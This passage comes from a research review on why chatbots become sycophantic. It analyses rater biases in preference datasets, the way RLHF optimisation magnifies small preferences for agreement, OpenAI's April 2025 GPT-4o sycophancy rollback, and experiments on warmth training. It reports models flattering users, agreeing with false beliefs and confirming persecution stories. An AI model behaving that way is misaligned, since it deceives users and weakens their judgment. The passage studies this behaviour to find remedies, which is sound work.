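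Independent rating may not always be better. Prompt writers know what they meant and may know facts about their situation that a stranger cannot check. A stranger who accepts the account in the prompt could reward a sycophantic answer that the writer, on reflection, would distrust. Some prompts are also more personal to their writers than others. Anthropic's workers wrote their own prompts, but someone paid to make up a question may not believe anything in it.

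Preferring answers that match one's own opinions is also not a social response to a machine. People can prefer a newspaper article that confirms their opinions without treating the newspaper as a person. So even if the conjecture is right, it would not show that CASA explains the bias.

No published study appears to have tested the conjecture directly. Shapira and colleagues' own experiments measured how existing reward models score agreement with false beliefs, but did not vary who supplied the labels. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on PRISM's author-coupled ratings. An automated judge scored these models half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale than models without that training. This fits the conjecture, but training on independent ratings might have had the same effect, and the study did not train a model on those.

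PRISM-X also offers weak evidence that sycophancy may sway raters who did not write the prompts. The researchers had GPT-4o play each participant and, in some cases, rank the conversations that the real person had held. Sycophancy predicted the simulated rankings about as well as it predicted the human ones. But the researchers told GPT-4o to judge as the real person would, and it may have learned to favor sycophancy from human labels in its own training.

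A direct test would be to ask strangers whether they share the belief in a prompt, then have them and the prompt's writer label the same pairs of answers. If people prefer the agreeing answer only because it matches their own belief, strangers who share the belief should choose it as often as the writers do. If the writers choose it more often, being the person the chatbot is talking to probably also matters.

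## What do existing preference datasets show?

Several research teams have searched public preference datasets for signs of social responses, although the datasets were not designed to detect them. The teams generally describe how the answers in each comparison differ, for example in length, tone or agreement with the user, and then check which differences predict the rater's choice. The results vary considerably between datasets, and some contradict the expectation that raters prefer a chatbot that sounds more like a person.

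### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) were the first to analyse whether preference labels favour agreement, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 random comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset in which paid workers chose between two replies in their own chats. GPT-4 compared each pair of replies on 23 features, including which was better written and which agreed better with the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" the user had stated. Each feature was scored +1 or −1 depending on which reply showed it more, or 0 if the replies were similar. A logistic regression, which uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model, then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen when the others were equal.

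The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in comparisons it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Replies that matched the user's views were more likely to win, as were truthful replies. But no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50 to 56 per cent, or a gap of 0.24 between Bradley–Terry scores. When Sharma and colleagues varied the analysis, matching the user's views was always among the strongest predictors but not always the strongest.

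The result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, because the feature covers every kind of agreement with the user's beliefs or preferences. That includes replies that aren't sycophantic, such as one that confirms a correct statement or keeps a recipe vegetarian on request.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. They used a language model to judge whether the claim was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set of 299 answers, the model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority human label 92 per cent of the time.

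The three datasets are HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, raters from five countries chose among four answers that a single model wrote to reflect different values. The table's last column excludes ties and is calculated from the other figures.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties |
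|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, because preferred answers were more agreeable only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points more often than they were less agreeable. That is fair for the datasets as a whole, but these figures include pairs whose answers were equally agreeable, which can't show whether raters favour agreement. When one answer was more agreeable, it won 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a modest but clear preference. These figures are not adjusted for other qualities of the answers, which may explain some of the advantage.

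Much of the preference for agreeable answers came from cases where the user's claim was valid. When users made valid factual claims, more agreeable answers had an advantage of over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Invalid claims are a better test of sycophancy, and for these the results differ between datasets. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, more agreeable answers had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters in Community Alignment also tended to reject answers that validated users' unsupported claims about themselves, with a disadvantage of 7.7 points for those answers. Some of these groups may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so the smaller figures could be due to chance.

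The Chatbot Arena figure for moral claims fits experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in which people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side in a conflict. But in all three datasets the people who wrote the prompts also judged the answers, so this alone cannot explain why the results differ so much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task matters, because Chatbot Arena visitors pick a favourite, whereas Community Alignment raters may be thinking more explicitly about values.

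The preference for agreement was also stronger when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. The importance of the claim had no consistent effect. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the advantage of agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

### Confidence, tone and length

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a program to find features of the answers, rather than choosing them in advance, so it could pick up features that researchers may not have thought to look for. The team converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair of answers. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes complicated data with a few simple components, then learned 32 recurring differences for each dataset.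 A typical pair showed about four of them.

GPT-5 read five examples of each difference and described it in words, such as "uses emojis". Movva and colleagues discarded descriptions that did not reliably fit other examples. They then estimated how much each remaining feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count constant. They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

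The features explain a good part of the labels. On average, predictions based on them achieved 67 per cent of the improvement over guessing that a trained reward model did. Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing, and 60 per cent of those explanations matched at least one feature found in the pair, compared with 33 per cent for features picked at random from the rest.

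Confidence helped in some datasets and hurt in others. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often, but that feature combines honest doubt with evasion, which raters have good reason to dislike. In PRISM, where people often raised controversial subjects, answers that stated definite opinions won 8 points less often, and answers that declined to give one won 14 points less often. Those raters apparently wanted the chatbot to engage with the subject without taking sides. If people generally judged an assertive machine to be more competent, confidence should have helped in PRISM too.

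An informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emojis, raised an answer's chances of being preferred in Chatbot Arena but lowered them in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Of the features that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets, informality had the largest effect in PRISM. As in Chatbot Arena, informality helped on Reddit, but users there were voting on comments written by other people, so this result isn't evidence of how they treat machines.

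Among these features, optimism about the subject is the closest to flattery. Community Alignment raters had a 12-point preference for answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis, the same raters showed little preference for unwarranted agreement. These findings are compatible because an answer can be optimistic about a plan without endorsing a false claim.

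Formatting and compliance often mattered more than any of these social features. In Chatbot Arena, responses with headings, lists and bold type gained 19 points, and responses that refused a request lost 31. In Community Alignment, responses written in paragraphs instead of bullet points lost 48 points, although Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of the raters preferred paragraphs.

Length also strongly predicts which answer people prefer. In PRISM-X, a follow-up to PRISM, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 returning participants four models' answers to the same opening prompt. Every additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. If the four answers were otherwise equal, one that was 100 characters longer than the rest would win about 34 per cent of the time instead of 25. This is not necessarily a bias, because longer answers may contain more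 useful information.

Participants also rated whole conversations from 0 to 100, and Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the chatbot's behaviour in each on ten-point scales. With length and the other traits held constant, ratings were 2.25 points higher for each additional point of sycophancy, 1.11 points higher for each point of "relationship-seeking" (acting as a friend rather than a tool), and 4.88 points higher for each point of specificity (giving concrete, tailored answers). Social behaviour therefore predicted higher ratings, though less strongly than specificity did. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who is enjoying a conversation may draw warmer replies from the chatbot.

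None of this isolates the effect of praise. Kirk and colleagues' sycophancy score combines unwarranted flattery with excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement, so agreement alone could explain the association.

Verhoeven and colleagues found less sign of sycophancy in PRISM and Community Alignment. They examined which of 84 coded features explained how well reward models predicted the labels in these datasets. The features included politeness, emotion and how far the chatbot presented itself as human. The three sycophancy features contributed very little. Length, compliance with the request and, in PRISM, which model had written the answer contributed much more. This is indirect evidence about raters, because the analysis explains reward models' performance, not raters' choices. It suggests that social features account for only a small part of what a reward model can learn from these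 datasets.

### Preferred answers sound slightly less human

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured tone in more than 400,000 texts and found that raters tended to choose the less human-like of two answers. Klein's pooled experiments might suggest the reverse, since people in them responded somewhat more favourably to more human-like chatbots.

Their measure, HumT, uses an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate whether a text sounds more like something a person said or something a thing said:

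HumT = log [ P("He said" or "She said" + text) / P("It said" + text) ]

Each P is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the phrase followed by the first 300 characters of the text, averaged over 100 runs. "Hello!" gets a positive score because it is far more likely to follow "she said" than "it said", while computer code gets a negative score. The measure therefore reflects whether a text sounds like a particular individual and doesn't capture other ways of being human-like, such as reasoning well. Four students who were familiar with the project also judged samples of the texts, and they generally agreed with the scores.

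Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts in five datasets, and the preferred answers had lower average scores in all of them. The gap was largest in PRISM, at about 4 per cent. To get this figure, the researchers converted the average scores back from logarithms:

(e^0.08 − e^0.04) / e^0.04 ≈ (1.08 − 1.04) / 1.04 ≈ 4%

The paper's text reports the higher score for the preferred answers, but this must be a slip, since it contradicts the paper's conclusion. The 4 per cent is the difference in tone between the average preferred answer and the average rejected one. It does not mean that raters chose human-like answers 4 per cent less often, and the effect on a rater's choice could be larger or smaller.

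Greetings were an exception. When PRISM participants just said hello, they preferred answers that were 3 per cent more human-like than the ones they rejected, although the difference was not statistically significant. That would make sense, because people who say hello mostly want a friendly reply. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers sounded less human within every topic, even life advice and creative writing. Cheng and colleagues found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models among PRISM's participants.

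Cheng and colleagues built similar measures for other social qualities by comparing other phrases, such as "my friend said" and "the stranger said". Human-like answers tended to sound socially close (a correlation of 0.87), feminine (0.47) and warm (0.45), and to score low on status (−0.80). Preferred answers were accordingly more distant and less warm. These correlations may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-2 calculated all the scores from the same texts in the same way.

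The researchers also trained a version of Llama 3 to sound less human and had three people compare its answer with the original model's for each of 500 prompts. People preferred the less human version in 40 per cent of the comparisons and the original in 36 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who chose the less human answers often called them less wordy and more to the point. One disliked an AI "implying that it's sorry" when it cannot feel anything. Others preferred the original because it was friendly and engaging.

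That near-tie raises a doubt about the main result. In PRISM and Chatbot Arena, the two answers often came from models of very different quality, and the weaker models may have made more human-sounding mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a small model told a user who asked its age that it was 30 years old. In another, the rejected answer to a programming question only cheerfully promised to help, while the preferred one explained what to do. A rater could have rejected these answers without minding their tone. Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that a model's identity mattered so much in PRISM makes this explanation more plausible.

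Two of the five datasets are also poor evidence about how people judge chatbots, because an AI system labelled UltraFeedback and people wrote the answers in the Reddit data. The remaining three support the finding, but PRISM-X complicates it, because participants in that study rated relationship-seeking chatbots higher. HumT measures the tone of an answer's first few lines, whereas Kirk and colleagues scored behaviour over a whole conversation and adjusted for length and specificity. People may ignore a phrase like "Happy to help!" and still appreciate a chatbot that acts interested in them.

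The HumT result counts against the simple idea that raters reward an answer for sounding human. It is consistent with CASA's claim that they apply social rules to machines, because the same rules can make people impatient with a chatty expert or suspicious of insincere sympathy. The result also does not make sycophancy less likely, since an answer written in the flat tone of an encyclopaedia can still tell users that they were right.

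### How stable are the judgments?

All these analyses assume that raters' labels record preferences they actually have. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that raters often have no such preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that their answers can change almost at random when they are asked again. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

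Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly identical prompts and answers more than once. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of these cases. They also report that the typical rater was inconsistent in 56 per cent of their cases. Both figures can be right only if a minority of very consistent raters supplied a large share of the cases.

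Among the inconsistent cases, 44 involved the same prompt, answer and model. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 57 per cent of these. One person, for example, rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 32 per cent, the rater seemed to construct a preference from different considerations each time. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they do not measure how common such ratings are in PRISM as a whole.

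In PRISM-X, participants scored four conversations and also ranked them in the same sitting. The conversation with the highest score was also ranked first in only 69 per cent of trials. That is far above the 25 per cent expected by chance, but the way of asking still changed people's favourite in almost a third of trials.

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

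In the paper's detailed results, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts more harmful than the less consistent half did, by an average of 13.19 points. The abstract instead describes this gap as the change in average ratings from this filtering. If filtering removed the less consistent half, and both halves had supplied equally many ratings, the overall average would rise by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

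Even so, the errors did not cancel out the way random noise would. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards permissive judgments among inconsistent raters. The scale may explain part of this bias, since someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 will look very consistent without having thought carefully about any of them. Inattention does not seem to fully explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks.

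PluriHarms does not contain choices between answers, so we can't infer that 18.6 per cent of preference labels would also change. Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring one prompt, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such choices reflect stable preferences. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

Unstable judgments can make labels random. Like careless clicks, random labels hide part of any real preference, so the small advantages for agreement or warmth may be underestimates. But a rater with no firm opinion may also choose based on whatever is most noticeable, such as a compliment or a friendly tone. Social features would then have the most influence where raters care least about the content. No analysis of these datasets has tested this.

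### Why did the rater choose the agreeable answer?

Suppose a Chatbot Arena visitor describes a quarrel and votes for the answer that takes their side. We can't tell from the vote alone why they chose it. They may have enjoyed the support, which would be a social response to the machine. They may already have believed they were right, which is the self-agreement Shapira and colleagues describe. Or they may have judged the answer better, perhaps because the other one lectured them or misunderstood what had happened.

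Statistical controls only partly solve this problem. Holding length and truthfulness constant rules out some explanations, but a language model often cannot check the truth about a quarrel from one person's account. Separating valid claims from invalid ones, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues do, helps more because agreement with an invalid claim is harder to justify as a good answer. It still does not show whether a rater preferred the answer because they enjoyed the agreement or because they believed the invalid claim too.

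Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows that people can prefer a sycophantic answer even when it is addressed to someone else. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one of them. Crowd-workers who had not written the prompts then compared an answer that corrected the user with one that convincingly agreed. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

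The workers could not have been enjoying agreement with their own statements, so some of them probably already held the misconception or found the argument for it convincing. The experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary preference data, because the researchers picked the most persuasive sycophantic answers from thousands of attempts.

The language models that code the features also add uncertainty. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used models to infer written principles from the labels in PRISM, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, and then to predict other labels from those principles. About 65 per cent of the predictions were right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Different models applying the same principle agreed on which answer it favoured only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for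 the same model run twice. A finding that raters prefer "warm" or "agreeable" answers therefore depends partly on which model coded the answers.

A feature can also predict choices for reasons its name does not suggest. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so Movva and colleagues doubt that hostility to environmentalism explains this. In the examples, the raters seem to have disliked answers that brought up sustainability when the prompt had nothing to do with it. Warmth could similarly mislead researchers if warm answers tend to be padded or to come from better models.

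Movva and colleagues add that a reward model can learn to associate a feature with preferred or rejected responses even if the feature did not cause people's preferences. A model trained on the Community Alignment labels could give lower scores to responses that discuss sustainability, even when the user asks about it. One trained on the Chatbot Arena votes could give higher scores to responses that take the user's side, whatever the voters' reasons were.

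## What does training do with biased labels, and what reduces the effect?

In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters chose the more agreeable of two answers about 59 per cent of the time. Training can turn a modest preference like this into a much larger change in behaviour, because the last stage of RLHF makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this stage makes a chatbot agree more often with a user's false belief.

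### How a small preference grows

Developers maximise the average score minus τ times the distance from the base policy. Shapira and colleagues write τ as 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each answer would be

new probability = base probability × e^(β × score) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When one answer scores higher than another by d, training multiplies the odds between them by e^(βd).

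Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base policy agrees with it 30 per cent of the time and corrects it 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that raters choose agreement over correction 60:40 and, for simplicity, that all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the scores is log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, or about 0.405. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. At β = 5 the multiplier is 7.6, so the odds rise from 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to 3.25, and the probability of agreement rises from 30 to 76 per cent.

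| β | Agreement if raters favour agreement 60:40 | Agreement if raters favour correction 60:40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.7% |

These raters chose the correction four times in ten, yet at β = 10 the chatbot hardly ever gives one. Strong optimisation pushes the chatbot towards whatever the majority prefers instead of reproducing the split among raters. The last column shows that this can also make a chatbot more truthful, so RLHF produces sycophancy only if sycophantic answers score higher.

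The table isn't a forecast for any real system. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores. Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited data for the reward model and exact optimisation of the policy, while real training only approximates the optimum.

Shapira and colleagues also point out that training causes almost no amplification when the base policy is confident enough to give the same kind of answer nearly every time. This holds only for weak optimisation. If the base policy in the example agreed 1 per cent of the time, agreement would rise to 1.5 per cent at β = 1 but to 37 per cent at β = 10. A well-informed base model therefore offers less protection when optimisation is strong.

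### Which labels make sycophancy rise?

Scores vary among answers that agree with a false belief and among answers that correct it. In general, training increases agreement if the average of e^(β × score) is higher for the base policy's agreeing answers than for its correcting ones. When β is small, comparing the two groups' average scores is enough.

To trace the scores back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic. A mixed pair is one agreeing and one correcting answer to the same prompt. The statistic is

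B = average over mixed pairs of log [ P(raters prefer the agreeing answer) / P(raters prefer the correcting answer) ]

with each pair weighted by how often the base policy would produce it. Pairs of two agreeing answers do not count, because they cannot show whether raters like agreement itself. In the example, B is 0.405.

If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and there is enough data to learn them perfectly, B equals the gap between the two groups' average scores. Weak optimisation then makes the chatbot more sycophantic if B is positive and less sycophantic if B is negative. If the formula fits the choices imperfectly, the result is certain only when B exceeds a margin that grows with the errors.

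B can be negative even when raters usually choose agreement, because it averages log-odds rather than wins. Suppose agreeing answers win 60 per cent of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs. In the remaining tenth, the agreeing answer is so bad that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but B is

0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.09

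so weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. A few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Counting how often the agreeable answer wins, as most analyses of preference datasets do, is therefore an imperfect guide to what training will do.

The effect of strong optimisation depends on the highest-scoring answers among those that agree with the user and those that correct them. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the other scores 3. If the base policy agrees 30 per cent of the time, agreement rises to 49 per cent at β = 1. At β = 3 it falls below 10 per cent, because the chatbot now gives the rare high-scoring correction most of the time. The reverse can also happen, with a few unusually high-scoring sycophantic answers coming to dominate the output. A developer who checks a lightly trained chatbot could therefore misjudge how it will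 behave after more training.

### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often the scores of existing reward models favour agreement. In some prompts, the user asks a factual question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and adds a doubtful guess, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers.

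Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

This also means the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Random scoring would have favoured agreement on about half of them, so these models had learned to favour accuracy to some extent. But on the third or so of prompts where they favoured agreement, training could push the chatbot towards agreeing with users who are wrong.

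Some of the measured gap may come from style. The instruction to support the user probably produced more encouraging and confident answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts also contain no misconception, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

One test of whether the scores predict behaviour used best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N has much the same effect as a larger β. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

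This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. It does show that the tilt was not limited to one set of answers, since a different language model wrote the answers for the second test. Shapira and colleagues also found more sycophancy in a chatbot after reinforcement learning than in the version it started from, but this finding comes from a single pair of models.

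The experiments did not test whether bias in raters' labels causes the bias in reward model scores. Testing this would require training reward models on labels with a known value of B and checking whether the scores shift as predicted. The mathematics makes the link plausible, but the public reward models could have become biased in other ways, for example by learning that answers that contradict the user tend to be worse.

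### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming more sycophantic after a change in training is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

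OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days and said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more technical detail. It said that the chatbot had flattered users and had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

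According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

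Reweighting can have this effect even if the individual rewards stay the same. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, and a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores agreement 0.8 higher than corrections. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish the real ones. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined reward favours correction by 0.24. With equal weights of 0.5, it favours agreement by 0.15, so optimisation pushes the model towards agreement instead.

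The tests before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and measured their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the chatbot. The group seemed to like the update. But if agreeable answers earn more approval, sycophancy will look like an improvement in a test based on approval, just as it did in training. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users.

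Both accounts come from OpenAI, the company responsible, and in the second it calls its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would have shown how much adding that data contributed. The case is good evidence that measuring user approval can fail to detect sycophancy, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings caused it.

### Do users approve of conversations that may harm them?

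Thumbs ratings from another company's chatbot show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations on Claude.ai for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave users with false beliefs, or if users hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

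The researchers also classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true in every subject area, so it isn't just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

Ratings differed more when there were signs that harm had occurred. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still approved more often than average. Those who had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgment against their own values approved much less often, and they often expressed regret in the conversation. People evidently give a chatbot lower ratings for harm they notice, but someone who has come to believe something false has no reason to complain.

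These findings don't show what the same users would have thought of a franker answer. Users rated one conversation at a time, and they had often asked for exactly what they got. The label "potential" also covers many conversations that probably did no harm.

A test in the same paper counts against the simplest version of the worry. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then selected the answers scored highest by a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. So this preference model did not show the lean found in the thumbs ratings, but it did not correct it either. The AI system that classified the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a moderate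 effect in either direction.

### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

Even if raters reward only a warm manner, training might change other behavior too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies and asked it questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

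On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and almost 12 when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average is a better guide to the typical effect.

Sycophancy accounts for only part of the 11-point gap. Most of the gap was there even when the user stated no belief, so the warm models had also become less accurate in ways unrelated to agreeing with the user. They did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test.

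The researchers trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, to check whether any extra training would raise error rates as much. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth was responsible for the warm models' extra errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that conclusion. They rebuilt the training set from the same source with almost ten times as many conversations, and added a neutral version that kept the original replies. Training on the neutral replies often lowered test scores at least as much as training on the warm ones. Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either version. DeepSeek-R1's score on school mathematics fell from 82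 to 55 per cent with the neutral replies and to 59 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between the long, casual conversations used in training and the short factual tests.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Two of Shi and colleagues' three models have only about 8 billion parameters, and in the first study only the smallest model lost general knowledge. A small model trained on many more conversations may forget more, whatever their tone. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test also left little room for a difference, because the models gave the non-sycophantic answer only about 4 to 6 per cent of the time even before the extra training.

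Another of their experiments partly supports the original claim. They wrote two sets of answers to the same 4,803 prompts, one warm throughout and the other with a tone suited to each task, such as firm for false claims and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models stand by their beliefs under pressure, all three models scored 7 to 29 points lower after training on the warm set than after training on the adapted set. But the firm answers probably differed from the warm ones in content as well as tone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of warmth.

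Prompting a model to play an agreeable character has less consistent effects. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), 9 of 13 models were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters, but most models were less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models by imitation rather than on preference labels, so their experiment does not show that raters' choices make chatbots warm. In the existing datasets, preferred answers sounded slightly less warm than rejected ones. The experiment does show a risk in deliberately making a chatbot warmer, as many developers do.

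### Changing who rates, and when

The most direct remedy is to collect less biased labels. Independent raters should help if the author-coupling conjecture is right, but nobody appears to have tested it.

Changing the rating task may matter as much as changing the raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the preference for agreement depends on the mixture of claims, users and instructions, which would help explain why it differs so much between datasets. They also describe how good labels can produce bias. If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, raters are right to prefer agreement, but the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Developers would have to fix that by adding more prompts in which the user is wrong, since neither independent raters nor better instructions would fix it.

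Clearer instructions seem to improve reward models overall. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports much better benchmark results from labels that people made and checked using a detailed protocol. But even trained annotators kept finding pairs too ambiguous to judge with confidence, and the benchmarks did not measure sycophancy.

Showing raters the same comparison twice would identify some of the labels that don't reflect a stable preference. For ordinary users, who won't answer repeated questions, *Users as Annotators* proposes that the company instead show answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users will choose at random, so the company can use each user's choices to decide whose labels to keep.

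These filters remove noise but not bias, since a rater who always prefers flattery is consistent. They can also make the bias stronger. In the 60:40 example, if random clicks reduced the recorded preference to 57:43, the chatbot would agree 64 per cent of the time at β = 5. Removing those clicks would raise agreement to 76 per cent. Filtering is still worthwhile because it also makes the evidence about quality clearer, but developers can't rely on it to reduce sycophancy.

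Repeating a comparison within the same shift would also miss the effect of strain on raters that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about, but repeating it on another day might reveal that effect.

Developers could delay ratings until people have had time to act on the advice. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but neither of its accounts reports a test of whether this works. The Claude.ai ratings suggest that delay would work for some harms. Someone who loses a friend after sending a message written by a chatbot will probably rate the advice lower a week later, but someone who has adopted a false belief may rate it just as highly, or higher. Many raters also don't return after a delay, and those who do may be the most satisfied.

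### Controlling for style and penalising agreement

Developers can also correct the reward instead of the labels. One way is to control for style, so that the reward model gives no credit for length, warmth or confidence in themselves. This would prevent some errors, but probably not the main one, since Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that siding with the user had a clear effect on ratings and a warm style did not. Length also explained little of the damage from warmth training. When Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for it, the increase in errors fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

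Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

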